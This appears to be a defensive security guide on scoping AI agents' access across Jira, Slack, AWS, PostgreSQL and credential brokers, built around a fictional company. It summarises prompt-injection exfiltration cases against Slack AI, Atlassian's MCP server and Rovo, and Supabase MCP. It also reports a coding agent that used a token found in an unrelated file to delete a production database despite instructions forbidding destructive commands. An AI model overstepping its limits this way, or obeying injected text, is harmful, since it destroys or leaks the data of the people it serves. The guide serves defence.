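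When an administrator allows reading, writing or searching, Atlassian by default also allows any permissions of the same kind that it adds later, so access can grow without a decision by Norbury. Norbury should turn this off, for the same reason that it prefers allowlists. It can also use a control that Atlassian (2026) announced on 29 September, which limits by app, space and data classification what outside AI tools can read and write. This could block every such tool from the security project, even when the head of support makes the request.

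The distinction between internal and customer-visible comments needs the most care. A comment on a support ticket is either internal or shared with the customer, and Atlassian's *Update comments restriction in Jira Service Management via REST API* says that roles can't restrict comments further. In the browser requests shown in Atlassian's *A Customer Notification was sent from an internal comment*, both kinds go to the same address and differ in one true-or-false value. Checking whether the account may comment gives the same result for both.

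People also write to customers by accident. Jehan explains in *Changes to transition screen comment behaviour in Jira Service Management* that Atlassian made "Internal note" the default on one type of screen after staff had done this.

Agents have had a worse version of the problem. In March, Dejan (2026) reported in *MCP Server for JSM* that every comment his company's agent made through Atlassian's server went to the customer and triggered an email. According to *Claude MCP enhancement*, a request on Atlassian's developer forum, this happened whatever visibility the agent asked for, because the tool used Jira's general comment function instead of the support desk's own. Users who replied to Duong (2026) in *Atlassian MCP connector with Claude* found that internal notes were still unsupported in June. Atlassian has since released a new version of the server, but its list of tools doesn't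 mention a choice of visibility for comments. Norbury should assume that customers will see any comment an agent makes through the server until a test on a dummy ticket shows otherwise.

A comment's audience can also change after someone writes it. In the self-hosted edition of Jira, moving a support ticket to a software or business project by default removes the restriction on its internal comments, so everyone who can open the ticket there can read them.

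### Slack tokens and channel membership

A Slack app has no access by default and gets it through scopes, as Slack explains. How far those scopes reach depends on the kind of token. Slack's *Tokens* describes three that matter for agents:

| Token | Channels it can read | Name on its messages | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot token | Those to which someone has added the bot | The app's | Not tied to any employee's account |
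| User token | All that the user can see | The user's | When the user's account closes |
| Workflow token | The bot's, plus some private ones of the person who started the workflow | The app's | After 15 minutes, or when the step ends |

With a bot token, channel membership works much like a role. Whoever adds the bot to a channel gives it access to the messages there, possibly without an administrator noticing. Norbury should therefore regularly compare the bot's channels with its registry.

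A user token gives an app delegated access from the person who authorizes it. The app doesn't need to be invited to channels, so one authorized by the head of engineering can read her private channels if its scopes allow it. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) recommends bot tokens for most features, including summaries.

A Slack workflow token can give a bot access to a private channel for one run only. Slack calls this "borrowed visibility". The person who started the workflow must belong to the channel, and the channel must be either where the workflow started or one that the person picked in the workflow's form.

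None of these tokens restricts where an app can post based on what it has read, so a bot that belongs to both a private channel and a general one can copy text between them.

### Live search and search over an index

To find the tickets and messages it needs to answer a question, an assistant can search Jira or Slack directly, or search an index, which is a copy of their text made earlier. An index is faster and can cover several systems at once, but the permissions copied with the text may be out of date.

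A live search gives user *u* a document *d* only if *u* is in readers_now(d), the set of people who can read it at the time of the query. An index that stores permissions checks readers_built(d) instead, the set at the time it copied them. The people who can wrongly get the document are those in the second set but no longer in the first:

leak(d) = readers_built(d) \ readers_now(d)

Say Norbury has 200 staff and rebuilds its index at 2:00 every morning. On Tuesday at 10:00, two things change:

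- **A member leaves a private channel.** Tom moves to sales, and an administrator removes him from the channel about a recent outage. At 11:00 he asks the assistant what caused it. A live search finds nothing in that channel for him. The index still lists him as a member, so the assistant can give him the answer until 2:00 on Wednesday, 16 hours after his removal.
- **A public channel becomes private.** Six people start discussing a customer's lawsuit in a public channel, then make it private. The index still records it as open to all 200 staff, so 194 people can get its contents through the assistant.

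An outdated index can also hide a document from someone who has just gained access, which is safer than showing it to someone who has lost access. An index that stores no permissions is worse than an outdated one, because it works like a shared service account that can read everything.

Norbury can keep most of the speed by using the index only to find candidates. For each one, the software then checks in the source system whether the user may open it, and fetches the current text before anything reaches the model. It needs the current text because the index may still hold a password that someone has deleted from the original message. This takes extra work, and if Leila can open only 3 of the first 20 results, the software has to look further down the list or answer from those 3 alone. For published help pages, which everyone may read, a nightly index is good enough.

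A live check can also use the wrong system's permissions. Atlassian's MCP server can fetch details of pull requests and builds from services connected to Jira. Its GitHub connector has a full-access setting that uses the user's GitHub permissions and a limited setting that uses their Jira permissions. With the limited setting, a user who can see a GitHub link in a ticket can retrieve what the ticket shows about it. According to Atlassian, the connectors for GitLab, Azure DevOps, Jenkins and Spinnaker always use Jira permissions in this way. A developer who loses access to a GitLab project may therefore still be able to retrieve the details shown in Jira tickets.

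### The audience rule

Even a correct live check shows only that the person asking may read the sources. If Leila asks her question in a channel, everyone in that channel can read the answer, including anyone without access to the sources.

The audience rule is that an answer may go to a destination only if everyone who can read there may read every source used:

readers(destination) ⊆ readers(source 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n)

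Suppose the summary poster posts a summary of a 9-person private channel in a 40-person private channel that includes those 9. The rule fails because the other 31 people gain access to information from a channel they can't open.

Adding sources can only make the rule harder to meet. If the summary also draws on a repository that 12 of the 40 people can read, including 6 of the original 9, only those 6 can read both sources. The other 34 would learn something from at least one source they can't read.

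Ordinary RBAC allows both versions. For the first, it makes two checks:

1. May the bot read the channel of 9? It may, because it is a member.
2. May the bot post in the channel of 40? It may, because it is a member there too.

Both results are correct. The rule also depends on whether each of the other 31 people is allowed to read the source, but RBAC never checks their permissions because they haven't requested anything. Checking the asker's permissions instead of the bot's doesn't help, since the asker may well be one of the 9.

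A channel's audience can be larger than its current membership. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* quotes Slack as saying that all members of a workspace can search and view public channels, whether or not they have joined them. If the channel of 40 were public and all 200 Norbury staff used the workspace, 191 people would gain access. In a private channel, someone who joins next month may be able to read this week's summary.

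The rule is stricter than the way support staff work. A customer can read replies to their ticket, so under the rule, a reply can use only published material and the parts of the ticket the customer can see. It couldn't use the internal ticket about the rounding bug that made the March invoice wrong. Support staff share this kind of information every day, and Norbury wants them to. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule to everything an agent posts automatically, and to let a person who is allowed to read the sources decide on exceptions.

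### Cases at Slack and Atlassian

In August 2024, the AI security firm PromptArmor told Slack that Slack AI, a feature that answers questions about a workspace's messages, could leak text from private channels. Slack AI could draw on the asker's private channels and every public channel in the same answer. Anyone in the workspace could create a public channel and so add to the text that the model read. The answer could also include a link with the private text in its address, and clicking the link sent that text to an outside server.

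Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It deployed a patch on 20 August, the day the finding became public. Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access.

Slack had a point about the permissions, because the asker was entitled to read every message used. The answer also satisfied the audience rule, since only the asker saw it. But the link could also send data to the outside server, and nobody had checked what could go there. The answer in PromptArmor's demonstration cited only the private channel, so the user would have had trouble tracing the link's source.

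Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, demonstrated for the network security company Cato Networks how a support ticket can leak internal data. An outsider opened a ticket, and a support engineer used an AI tool to process it through Atlassian's MCP server. The tool had the engineer's permissions to read the ticket and internal data and to write in the ticket. It wrote internal data in the ticket, where the outsider could read it, although the outsider never had access to the MCP server.

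The audience rule would have blocked that comment because the outsider wasn't allowed to read the internal data. Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking or raising an alert for MCP calls that create, add or edit content. Cato sells a product that does this, but a company can get much the same protection by not giving the tool write permission.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a 2026 case in which Rovo, Atlassian's built-in AI assistant, could send Jira and Confluence data to an outside server by opening a web address that contained the data. Blocking writes wouldn't have prevented this, because Rovo needed only the user's permission to read the data and its own ability to open web addresses. Turning off web search for the whole organization didn't help either, because that setting left the tool for opening addresses in place.

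PromptArmor reported this to Atlassian in May and published its findings on 5 August, saying Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) had found no confirmed fix by 8 August. It also reports a separate flaw, found by the security company Varonis, in which one click on a prepared link could make Rovo send out data. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July. Both flaws exposed only data that the signed-in user could read, and neither report describes an attack on a real organization.

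Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans, so Norbury should decide about it separately from its own agents. An administrator can block Rovo for particular apps, but The Hacker News notes that if a site runs several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat stay available until the administrator blocks it for all of them. Rovo runs on Atlassian's servers, so a network rule at Norbury probably couldn't stop its web requests.

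### Settings for the reply drafter and the summary poster

Norbury doesn't need software that tracks sources automatically if it fixes each agent's sources and destination in advance. These settings do that for its two agents:

| Setting | Reply drafter | Summary poster |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The employee who asks | Its own Slack bot, and a service account in Jira |
| Sources | Customer and internal support tickets that the employee can open | Named channels, repositories and ticket projects that everyone in the destination can open |
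| Write access | None in Jira or Slack | One message per run, which fixed code posts |
| Destination | The employee's own screen | One private channel without customers |
| Release | The employee edits and sends the reply | Automatic, if the membership check passes |
| Web tools | None | None; link previews off |

The drafter shows its draft on Leila's screen instead of saving it in the ticket. This avoids the uncertainty about internal notes and keeps the customer's words out of the internal tickets that the summary poster reads. One of the replies to Duong recommends the same arrangement, in which the AI tool writes the note and a person posts it.

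Norbury can keep the drafter from writing by leaving the scope `write:jira:agent-interface` out of its token. The administrator's switch for `write_jira` would also work, but it applies to the whole organization and would affect any other agent that needs to write.

For jobs that run without a user, Atlassian's *Configuring authentication via API token* offers a personal token or a service account key. A job that posts summaries to Slack should use the service account key, since a personal token would give it an employee's permissions. The job's model returns only the summary text. Separate code holds the Slack token and channel name, so nothing the model reads can change where the summary goes.

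Before posting, that code compares the channel's members with the people who may read each source. If a contractor has joined the channel but can't open one of the repositories, the code withholds the summary and alerts its owner. The private 9-person channel isn't a permitted source for the summary that goes to 40 people. If those 9 want a summary too, Norbury can set up a second bot that reads their channel and posts only there.

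Link previews need their own setting. Slack may fetch a web address in a message to show its title and image, which can leak any private text in that address before anyone clicks. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice that apps can turn previews off for each message they post, using `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`.

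Leila still has to notice any internal details in a draft, and she may stop reading closely after fifty good ones. If that worries Norbury, it can split the drafter into two agents. The customer-facing agent would receive only the visible part of the customer's ticket and the published help pages, so its drafts would satisfy the audience rule. The internal agent would explain the rounding bug to Leila, and she would decide what to add to the reply. This would take her longer, but the reply would contain internal information only if she typed it herself.

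## Setting permissions on cloud accounts and databases

Norbury's log reader helps staff investigate errors, so it needs access to the cloud account that runs the invoicing software. Suppose that account is with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The same kind of credential that reads a log file there can also delete a database or create new identities, so a mistake in its permissions can do much more damage than one in a chat workspace.

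### How AWS combines its limits

AWS refuses a request unless a policy allows it, except when the request comes from the account's root user, which has full access. A policy lists actions that an administrator allows or denies, along with the objects they apply to. Four kinds matter for the log reader:

- The role's own policy grants permissions. In AWS, a role is an identity that software takes on for a session, as well as a set of permissions.
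- A permissions boundary caps what the role's own policy can grant.
- A session policy narrows a single session. The program that starts the session supplies it.
- A service control policy limits every identity in an AWS account. A company with several accounts can set it centrally.

According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, the effective permissions are generally the intersection of these policies, and an explicit denial in any of them overrides every permission:

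P(session) = (Role ∩ Boundary ∩ Session ∩ Organization) \ Denied

A careless grant in the role's own policy therefore has no effect unless the other layers also allow the action. But a layer doesn't limit anything if nobody has set it up, for example if the role has no boundary or the program starting the session passes no session policy.

The host application should start the session and choose its policy, because an agent that can start its own sessions can leave the session policy out. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends putting broad limits in the role and its boundary, and limits for a single operation in the session policy. Policies can also include conditions such as region, time of day or source network.

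The log reader answers a particular engineer, so the host can write a session policy that covers only what that engineer may read. This is one way to get the intersection P(agent) ∩ P(user), as long as the host's record of the engineer's access is up to date.

### One request through the layers

An engineer on the invoicing team asks why some invoices failed overnight. Norbury keeps its logs as files in AWS storage, with one folder for each service. The relevant policies are as follows:

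- An administrator in a hurry gave the log reader's role every action on the log files, including deletion.
- The boundary allows only reading from storage.
- The session policy allows only reading the invoicing folder, since this engineer has no access to the others.
- The organization's policy allows everything except deleting logs, which it explicitly denies.

| Request | Role's policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organization's policy | Result |
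|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoicing log | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read the sign-in log | Allows | Allows | Doesn't allow | Allows | Refused |
| Delete the invoicing log | Allows | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | Denies | Refused |
| Read the database password | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | Allows | Refused |

When the log reader requests the invoicing log, AWS first checks all applicable policies for an explicit denial. There is none, so AWS checks the organization's policy, the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy, and each one allows the request. AWS rejects the deletion as soon as it finds the explicit denial. The administrator's mistake does no harm here, but it would if the role had no other layers.

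### When a resource grants access itself

Some AWS resources, including storage folders' parent "buckets" and stored passwords, can have their own policies that name who may use them. Within one account, these grants add to the role's policy, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains. Whether the boundary and session policy still limit them depends on how the administrator identifies the log reader. AWS (2025) gives the rules in draft documentation for its European cloud:

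| The resource's policy grants access to | Do the boundary and session policy limit it? |
|---|---|
| The log reader's role, by name | Yes |
| One particular session of that role, by name | No |
| Everyone, on condition that the caller has that role | No |

If a grant takes either of the last two forms, the formula becomes:

P(session) = (((Role ∩ Boundary ∩ Session) ∪ Resource) ∩ Organization) \ Denied

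If the policy on the database password uses the "everyone, on condition" form, the log reader can read the password even though its role, boundary and session policy don't allow it. An explicit denial would still prevent this. Norbury should start from an allowlist and also explicitly deny the few things the log reader must never do, such as reading stored passwords. It should test this setup in its own account, particularly if the resource is in a different account from the role, because AWS evaluates those requests differently.

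An agent can also get around its limits by creating a new identity. The log reader has no reason to create identities, but an agent that sets up cloud services may need to. In an example from AWS, an administrator, María, lets Zhang create users only if he attaches a boundary that she wrote and he can't edit. When he forgets the boundary, AWS refuses to create the user.

Zhang can still create a user with access to storage that he can't open himself, and then create access keys for that user. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with the storage. Norbury should assume that an agent in Zhang's position can reach everything inside the boundary for new users.

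### The default account on Google's Vertex AI

A company may also give an agent broad permissions by accepting the account that a cloud provider creates for it. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI systems. The Hacker News (2026) covered it in March.

The researchers built and deployed a malicious agent and obtained the credentials of the service account that Google had assigned to it by default. With these credentials, they could read every file in the customer project's cloud storage, whatever the agent's job was, and download Google's private software images.

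The account's token had scopes that could cover Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit those scopes. The scopes alone gave no access, because using those services also required permissions that Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 still considers the scopes a weakness, since they could become usable if those permissions were granted later.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It recommended that customers replace the default account with a dedicated service account with only the permissions the agent needs. It also told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the default account from altering Google's production images. Google has since changed the deployment process that the researchers used, but Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the account's default permissions.

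Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself, so the test shows how much a compromised agent could read, but not how easily an outsider could compromise one. Switching to a dedicated account would do little beyond improving the logs if the company gave it the same permissions as the default account.

Broad default accounts can also give employees extra access. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, reported two default configurations in Vertex AI that let users with few permissions take on a service account's greater permissions. Norbury's list of who can read its production logs should therefore include anyone who can change or control the log reader.

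### Deriving permissions from activity logs

AWS advises starting a dedicated account's role with no permissions and adding those the task requires. Its IAM Access Analyzer tool generates a policy from the actions recorded in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log.

This works well for software that repeats itself. A backup script performs the same actions every night, so a week of logs probably contains nearly everything it needs. An agent's next task may need an action that it has never used before. If it needs a given action in a fraction *q* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* logged runs don't include that action is:

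P(missing) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If the log reader needs an action for only one question in 100, there is a 37% chance that a log of 100 questions won't include it. If there are 20 such actions, the policy generated from that log will lack about seven of them on average. Staff will then get errors, and an administrator under pressure may grant far more than the missing action. AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after an error without first checking whether the request was legitimate.

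Agents sometimes use more access than a task requires, so the log can also include unnecessary permissions. If the log reader opens sign-in logs while looking into an invoice, a policy generated from its activity will allow it to keep doing so. The log shows which permissions the agent used, but not whether the task required them or whether prompt injection caused the action.

A log is more useful as a check on a role that an administrator has derived from the task:

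| | The log contains the action | The log doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires it | Keep it | Keep it, and test that it works |
| The task doesn't require it | Remove it, and find out why the agent used it | Remove it |

In this table, a permission stays if the task needs it, and the administrator uses the log to find what to look into. Sometimes the log shows a step that the administrator forgot, and the task description needs correcting. AWS recommends reviewing unused permissions every quarter, which is a good use of logs as long as someone checks for rare but necessary jobs, such as closing the annual accounts.

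### Row-level security in databases

Cloud policies may control whether the log reader can connect to a database, but they often can't control which rows it reads once connected. Many databases have their own permissions for this. In PostgreSQL, for example, an administrator can let an account read one table and not another, or add row-level security, which limits the account to certain rows within a table.

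Say Norbury has a table of invoices in which each row names an account manager. A row-level rule could make each row visible only to the database user with that name. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database evaluates the rule before the conditions in the query, except for some functions that are guaranteed not to leak data. Such a rule suits an agent that writes its own queries, because even a query for the whole table returns only the permitted rows.

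If row-level security is on and no rule exists, no rows are visible. PostgreSQL combines multiple rules by type. At least one permissive rule *a* must allow the row, and every restrictive rule *b* must allow it too:

visible(r) = (a₁(r) or … or aₘ(r)) and b₁(r) and … and bₙ(r)

Norbury could use a restrictive rule to hide invoices involved in a legal dispute from the agent, even when the account manager's rule would show them.

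The protection has several gaps. Superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute are always exempt, and the table's owner normally is too. The rules also don't cover commands that act on a whole table, such as `TRUNCATE`, which empties it. The rule in the invoice example depends on the database user for the connection, so it can't distinguish between account managers if an MCP server connects as "assistant" for everyone.

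Filtering also produces no warning. If someone asks for the total of all unpaid invoices, the agent may add up only the visible rows and present the result as complete. PostgreSQL has a setting that returns an error instead of filtering, which would be safer for reports that need every row.

Read-only access and row-level access are separate limits, and Norbury has to check both. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes a role that can read all tables but must follow row-level rules unless an administrator exempts it. A read-only account can still see every row if no row-level rules restrict it, while an account limited to a few rows can still have permission to delete them.

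### The exempt role in the Supabase case

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a demonstration by the company General Analysis in which row-level rules existed but didn't apply. A developer used the assistant in Cursor to list recent support tickets through the MCP server of Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. Text in a customer's ticket could lead the assistant to read a private table of access tokens and copy its contents into the ticket, where the customer could see them.

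The assistant connected as `service_role`, which Supabase's *Postgres Roles* describes as a role for bypassing row-level security. A rule that kept customers out of the token table therefore had no effect on the assistant. The assistant could also write to the ticket, so this one connection was enough to leak the tokens.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that the server didn't bypass row-level security. It acknowledged that the server could run with higher privilege, as it had in this case. The two accounts are compatible because PostgreSQL enforced its rules correctly, but those rules exempted the assistant's role. Testing the rules while signed in as a customer wouldn't have revealed the problem, so an administrator has to test them under the assistant's role.

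Supabase now advises connecting its MCP server only to development projects with made-up or disguised data. For companies that must use real data, it recommends limiting the server to one project and running it in read-only mode. This mode runs queries as a read-only database user and disables tools that make changes, such as deleting branches. It would have stopped the assistant from writing in the ticket, but Willison still saw an enormous risk in giving an agent read access, because the agent may have another way to send the data out.

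The read-only setting is also a parameter in the server's address, so anyone who can edit that address can remove it. The connection's token may still allow writes, since Supabase requires manually created OAuth apps to have write access for every available scope. If one of Norbury's agents needs production data, a safer choice is a dedicated database account that can read only the necessary tables, owns none of them and cannot bypass row-level rules.

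### A production database deleted without an attacker

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor and doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

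The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands, but the token's permissions allowed the deletion.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says tokens could already be limited to a workspace, project or environment. He acknowledges that the token page didn't make the choice clear and that PocketOS had ended up with the broadest type.

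A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But managing production domains requires some access to production, and Abdelwahab doesn't list a token limited to domain operations. The closest option he describes is OAuth, which offers granular permissions but is meant for outside apps. Crane therefore has a point about limiting tokens by operation, although he is wrong about limiting them by environment.

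Railway's users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but a deletion made through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. The agent's request also removed access to the volume's backups. Crane says these were stored in the volume itself, and that the most recent backup he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups look unavailable.

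More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but PocketOS couldn't restore from those by itself. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the interface now have the same 48-hour delay. Railway also delays the deletion of backups.

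### Separations that limit the damage

The PocketOS agent apparently assumed that its deletion would affect only staging. Several separations can limit the damage from a mistake like this, although each leaves something uncovered:

| Separation | Damage it prevents | Damage it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct production account | Changes to production with a staging credential | Changes with a production credential that the agent finds |
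| A read-only account on the live database | Changes to the data | Slow service caused by the agent's heavy queries |
| A read-only copy | Changes to the live data, and most slowdowns | Leaks of anything in the copy |
| A delay before deletion takes effect | Permanent loss before anyone notices | Wrong edits, or deletions noticed too late |
| A backup that needs a different credential to delete | Loss of the data and the backup together | Loss of changes made since the last backup |

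*Manage data security in your service*, from the database host Tiger Data, distinguishes the second row from the third. It says that a read-only role doesn't isolate resources and recommends using a read replica, a continuously updated copy of the database, to isolate them. A replica can't replace a backup, because a deletion on the live database normally reaches the replica within seconds.

A deletion delay also protects only the kind of object it applies to. Railway's delay covers volumes, but an agent with a database password could delete every row and leave the volume in place. Norbury should therefore give the log reader no database password, and require a person to approve deletions by any agent that needs to delete data.

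For each agent, Norbury needs at least one recent backup that the agent couldn't delete even with every credential within its reach, including any it might find in a file. At PocketOS, a single token was enough to delete both the live volume and its usual backups.

Norbury can meet this condition by keeping backups in a second AWS account. The nightly job in the production account can add backups there but can't overwrite or delete them, and no agent's machine holds a credential for the second account. If the job runs at 2:00 and an agent deletes the database at 17:00, Norbury loses 15 hours of invoices. Hourly backups would reduce that to an hour at most, provided they work. Norbury can confirm that only by regularly restoring one.

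## Keeping credentials away from the model

The PocketOS agent couldn't have deleted the production database if it had been unable to read the token it used. An agent that has read a secret may also repeat it in a comment, a log entry or a web request. Norbury therefore has to find the secrets its agents can read and move them to where the agents can't read them.

### Where an agent finds secrets

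An agent that can run commands has the most places to look:

| Place | How a secret gets there | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | A user pastes a key into the chat | Block text that looks like a key, and offer a connector instead |
| Environment variables | The host passes its own settings to each program it starts | Start the agent with only the settings it needs |
| Configuration files | A developer saves a key in `.env` or `mcp.json` | Leave these files out of the agent's container |
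| Shell history | Someone types a command that contains a password | Give the agent its own empty home folder |
| Logs | A debugging line prints a whole request | Remove credentials before writing the log |
| Data that tools return | A colleague pastes a password into a ticket | Search the source for secrets and replace them |

Read-only access to a folder doesn't protect the secrets in it, because the agent only has to read a secret to use it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to leave out of the folder, including cloud credentials, saved Git passwords and private keys.

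Agent software often adds a program's output to the model's context, so a leftover debugging line can expose a secret. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do) and found that 520 leaked credentials, 437 of them through carelessness rather than malice. Debugging messages and similar output made up 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless group. A developer might print a token to check that a login works, then forget to delete that line before publishing.

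MCP servers can have the same fault. Yan, Xu and colleagues (*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, 2026) analysed the code of 10,655 servers and found that 1,317 (12.4%) could leak sensitive data through channels such as logs, error messages and tool results. The figure covers personal details as well as credentials. The researchers traced possible routes through the code, so the figure counts servers at risk of leaking data, not actual leaks.

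GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian partly blames set-up guides with instructions to put keys directly into these files. The company sells software that detects exposed secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but a count of working keys is less open to interpretation than a survey.

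GitGuardian says that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that about 28% of incidents start outside repositories, in places like Slack, Jira and Confluence. Norbury's summary poster could therefore read a password that somebody shared during an outage, even if its role is correct.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of one company's nine agents. One agent had 12 API keys in a file that its shell loaded at startup. Another kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read.

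Deleting an exposed secret isn't enough, because somebody may already have a copy. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. Norbury has to revoke an exposed key and issue a new one.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a separate component that holds secrets and attaches them to approved requests. Suppose the summary poster needs the internal tickets that staff closed this week:

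1. The agent asks the broker for the tickets. Its request contains no Jira key.
2. The broker identifies the agent. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for running agents, the request carries a token tied to the agent's session. Maiti instead runs a broker beside each agent, which the agent contacts over a local connection.
3. The broker checks whether its policy lets this agent make this request, and refuses if it doesn't.
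4. The broker fetches the key from a vault (a protected store for secrets) or obtains a short-lived token, then adds it to the request.
5. The broker forwards the request to Jira, which checks the account's permissions as usual.
6. The broker removes any secrets from Jira's reply before it passes the reply to the agent. It also keeps them out of its own logs.

The broker has to tie each key to a particular address. Otherwise, an agent could ask it to contact a stranger's server and the broker would send the Jira key there.

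The last step is the least reliable. The broker can search the reply for the exact key it just attached, but it may miss an encoded copy. It has no list of the passwords that staff have pasted into tickets. It can look for text that resembles a password, but this will miss some passwords and remove some harmless text.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's broker with 16 checks. Code in the agent's environment could call GitHub, but the researchers couldn't find the key in the environment variables, the files they searched or the request the code prepared. They also contacted three websites that repeat whatever they receive, and none returned the key.

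All 16 checks passed, but this was a small test by a vendor. The test didn't cover redirects, in which a permitted site sends the caller to another address. Norbury should test whether its broker would send the key to that address too. The researchers also found a connector that didn't work because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. No secret leaked, but a developer in a hurry might work around such a fault by putting the key back in a file.

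Encryption makes brokers harder to set up. If the agent's program opens an encrypted connection directly to Jira, a broker in between can't read the request or add a key. Anthropic describes two solutions:

- A custom tool runs outside the agent's environment and makes the authenticated call itself.
- A proxy decrypts the agent's traffic, adds the key and encrypts it again. The agent's machine has to trust the proxy's certificate.

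Docker uses a proxy for its local sandboxes. The agent receives only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key. This suits coding agents that run many different programs, but the proxy can read everything it decrypts, so it needs strong protection itself. Custom tools are simpler for Norbury's agents because each agent contacts only a few systems. The issue labeller needs neither a proxy nor custom tools, because GitHub already runs it in a container without secrets.

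Anthropic argues that narrow scopes alone aren't enough, because they assume a model can't do certain things with a limited token, and models keep improving. In Anthropic's earlier design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, and an attacker who obtained those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. These are good reasons to use a broker, but its credentials still need narrow scopes, since a misled agent can ask the broker for anything the policy and those credentials allow.

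### Proving identity without a stored key

The broker also has to prove its identity to the vault. If it does this with a permanent password in a file, Norbury still has a permanent secret to protect. With workload identity, the broker doesn't need that password. The platform that starts a program signs a statement identifying it, and another service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that uses the platform's identity in this way to fetch secrets while it runs.

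Norbury can do the same in its build pipeline. Suppose its release job has been using a permanent AWS key to upload finished software. Norbury can replace that key with the following exchange:

1. GitHub signs a statement for the job that names its repository and branch.
2. The job sends the statement to AWS.
3. AWS checks the signature and compares the details with Norbury's rule, which accepts only jobs from `main` in the invoicing repository.
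4. AWS returns credentials for the release role that expire after 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads the software.

Norbury no longer has an AWS key to store or replace, but it now depends on GitHub to protect GitHub's own signing key.

If the rule in the third step accepted every repository that Norbury owns, an agent that could change a workflow in a test repository could obtain the release role. An agent inside the release job might also be able to request the credentials, because programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job share one machine. Norbury should run agents in a separate job that can't request this statement.

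A short-lived token may still work for anyone who copies it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of agents that pass work to each other, addresses this by tying each token to the workload identity of the agent that receives it, so that a thief who can't also prove that identity can't use the token.

### What a shorter lifetime changes

A 90-day key works for 129,600 minutes, so a copy stolen as soon as the key is issued works 8,640 times as long as a copy of a 15-minute token.

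The difference may be larger in practice, because people often don't replace keys on time. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. A token with a built-in expiry stops working even if everyone forgets about it. However, the NSA notes that MCP's core specification doesn't require tokens to expire or companies to replace them.

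Norbury also has to check for refresh tokens, which let an app obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. If a thief steals a 90-day refresh token, limiting access tokens to 15 minutes offers little protection. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* prevents a similar problem by never letting a new token outlast the identity token used to request it.

| Event | 90-day key | 15-minute token, no refresh token |
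|---|---|---|
| A thief finds a copy in a log from yesterday | Works for up to 89 more days | Has expired |
| An attacker stays on the machine that receives the credentials | Works until it expires | Expires, but the attacker can take the next one |
| A misled agent deletes data | Works | Works |

Short credential lifetimes give little protection in the last case. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and an agent could do that 100 times before a 15-minute credential expired.

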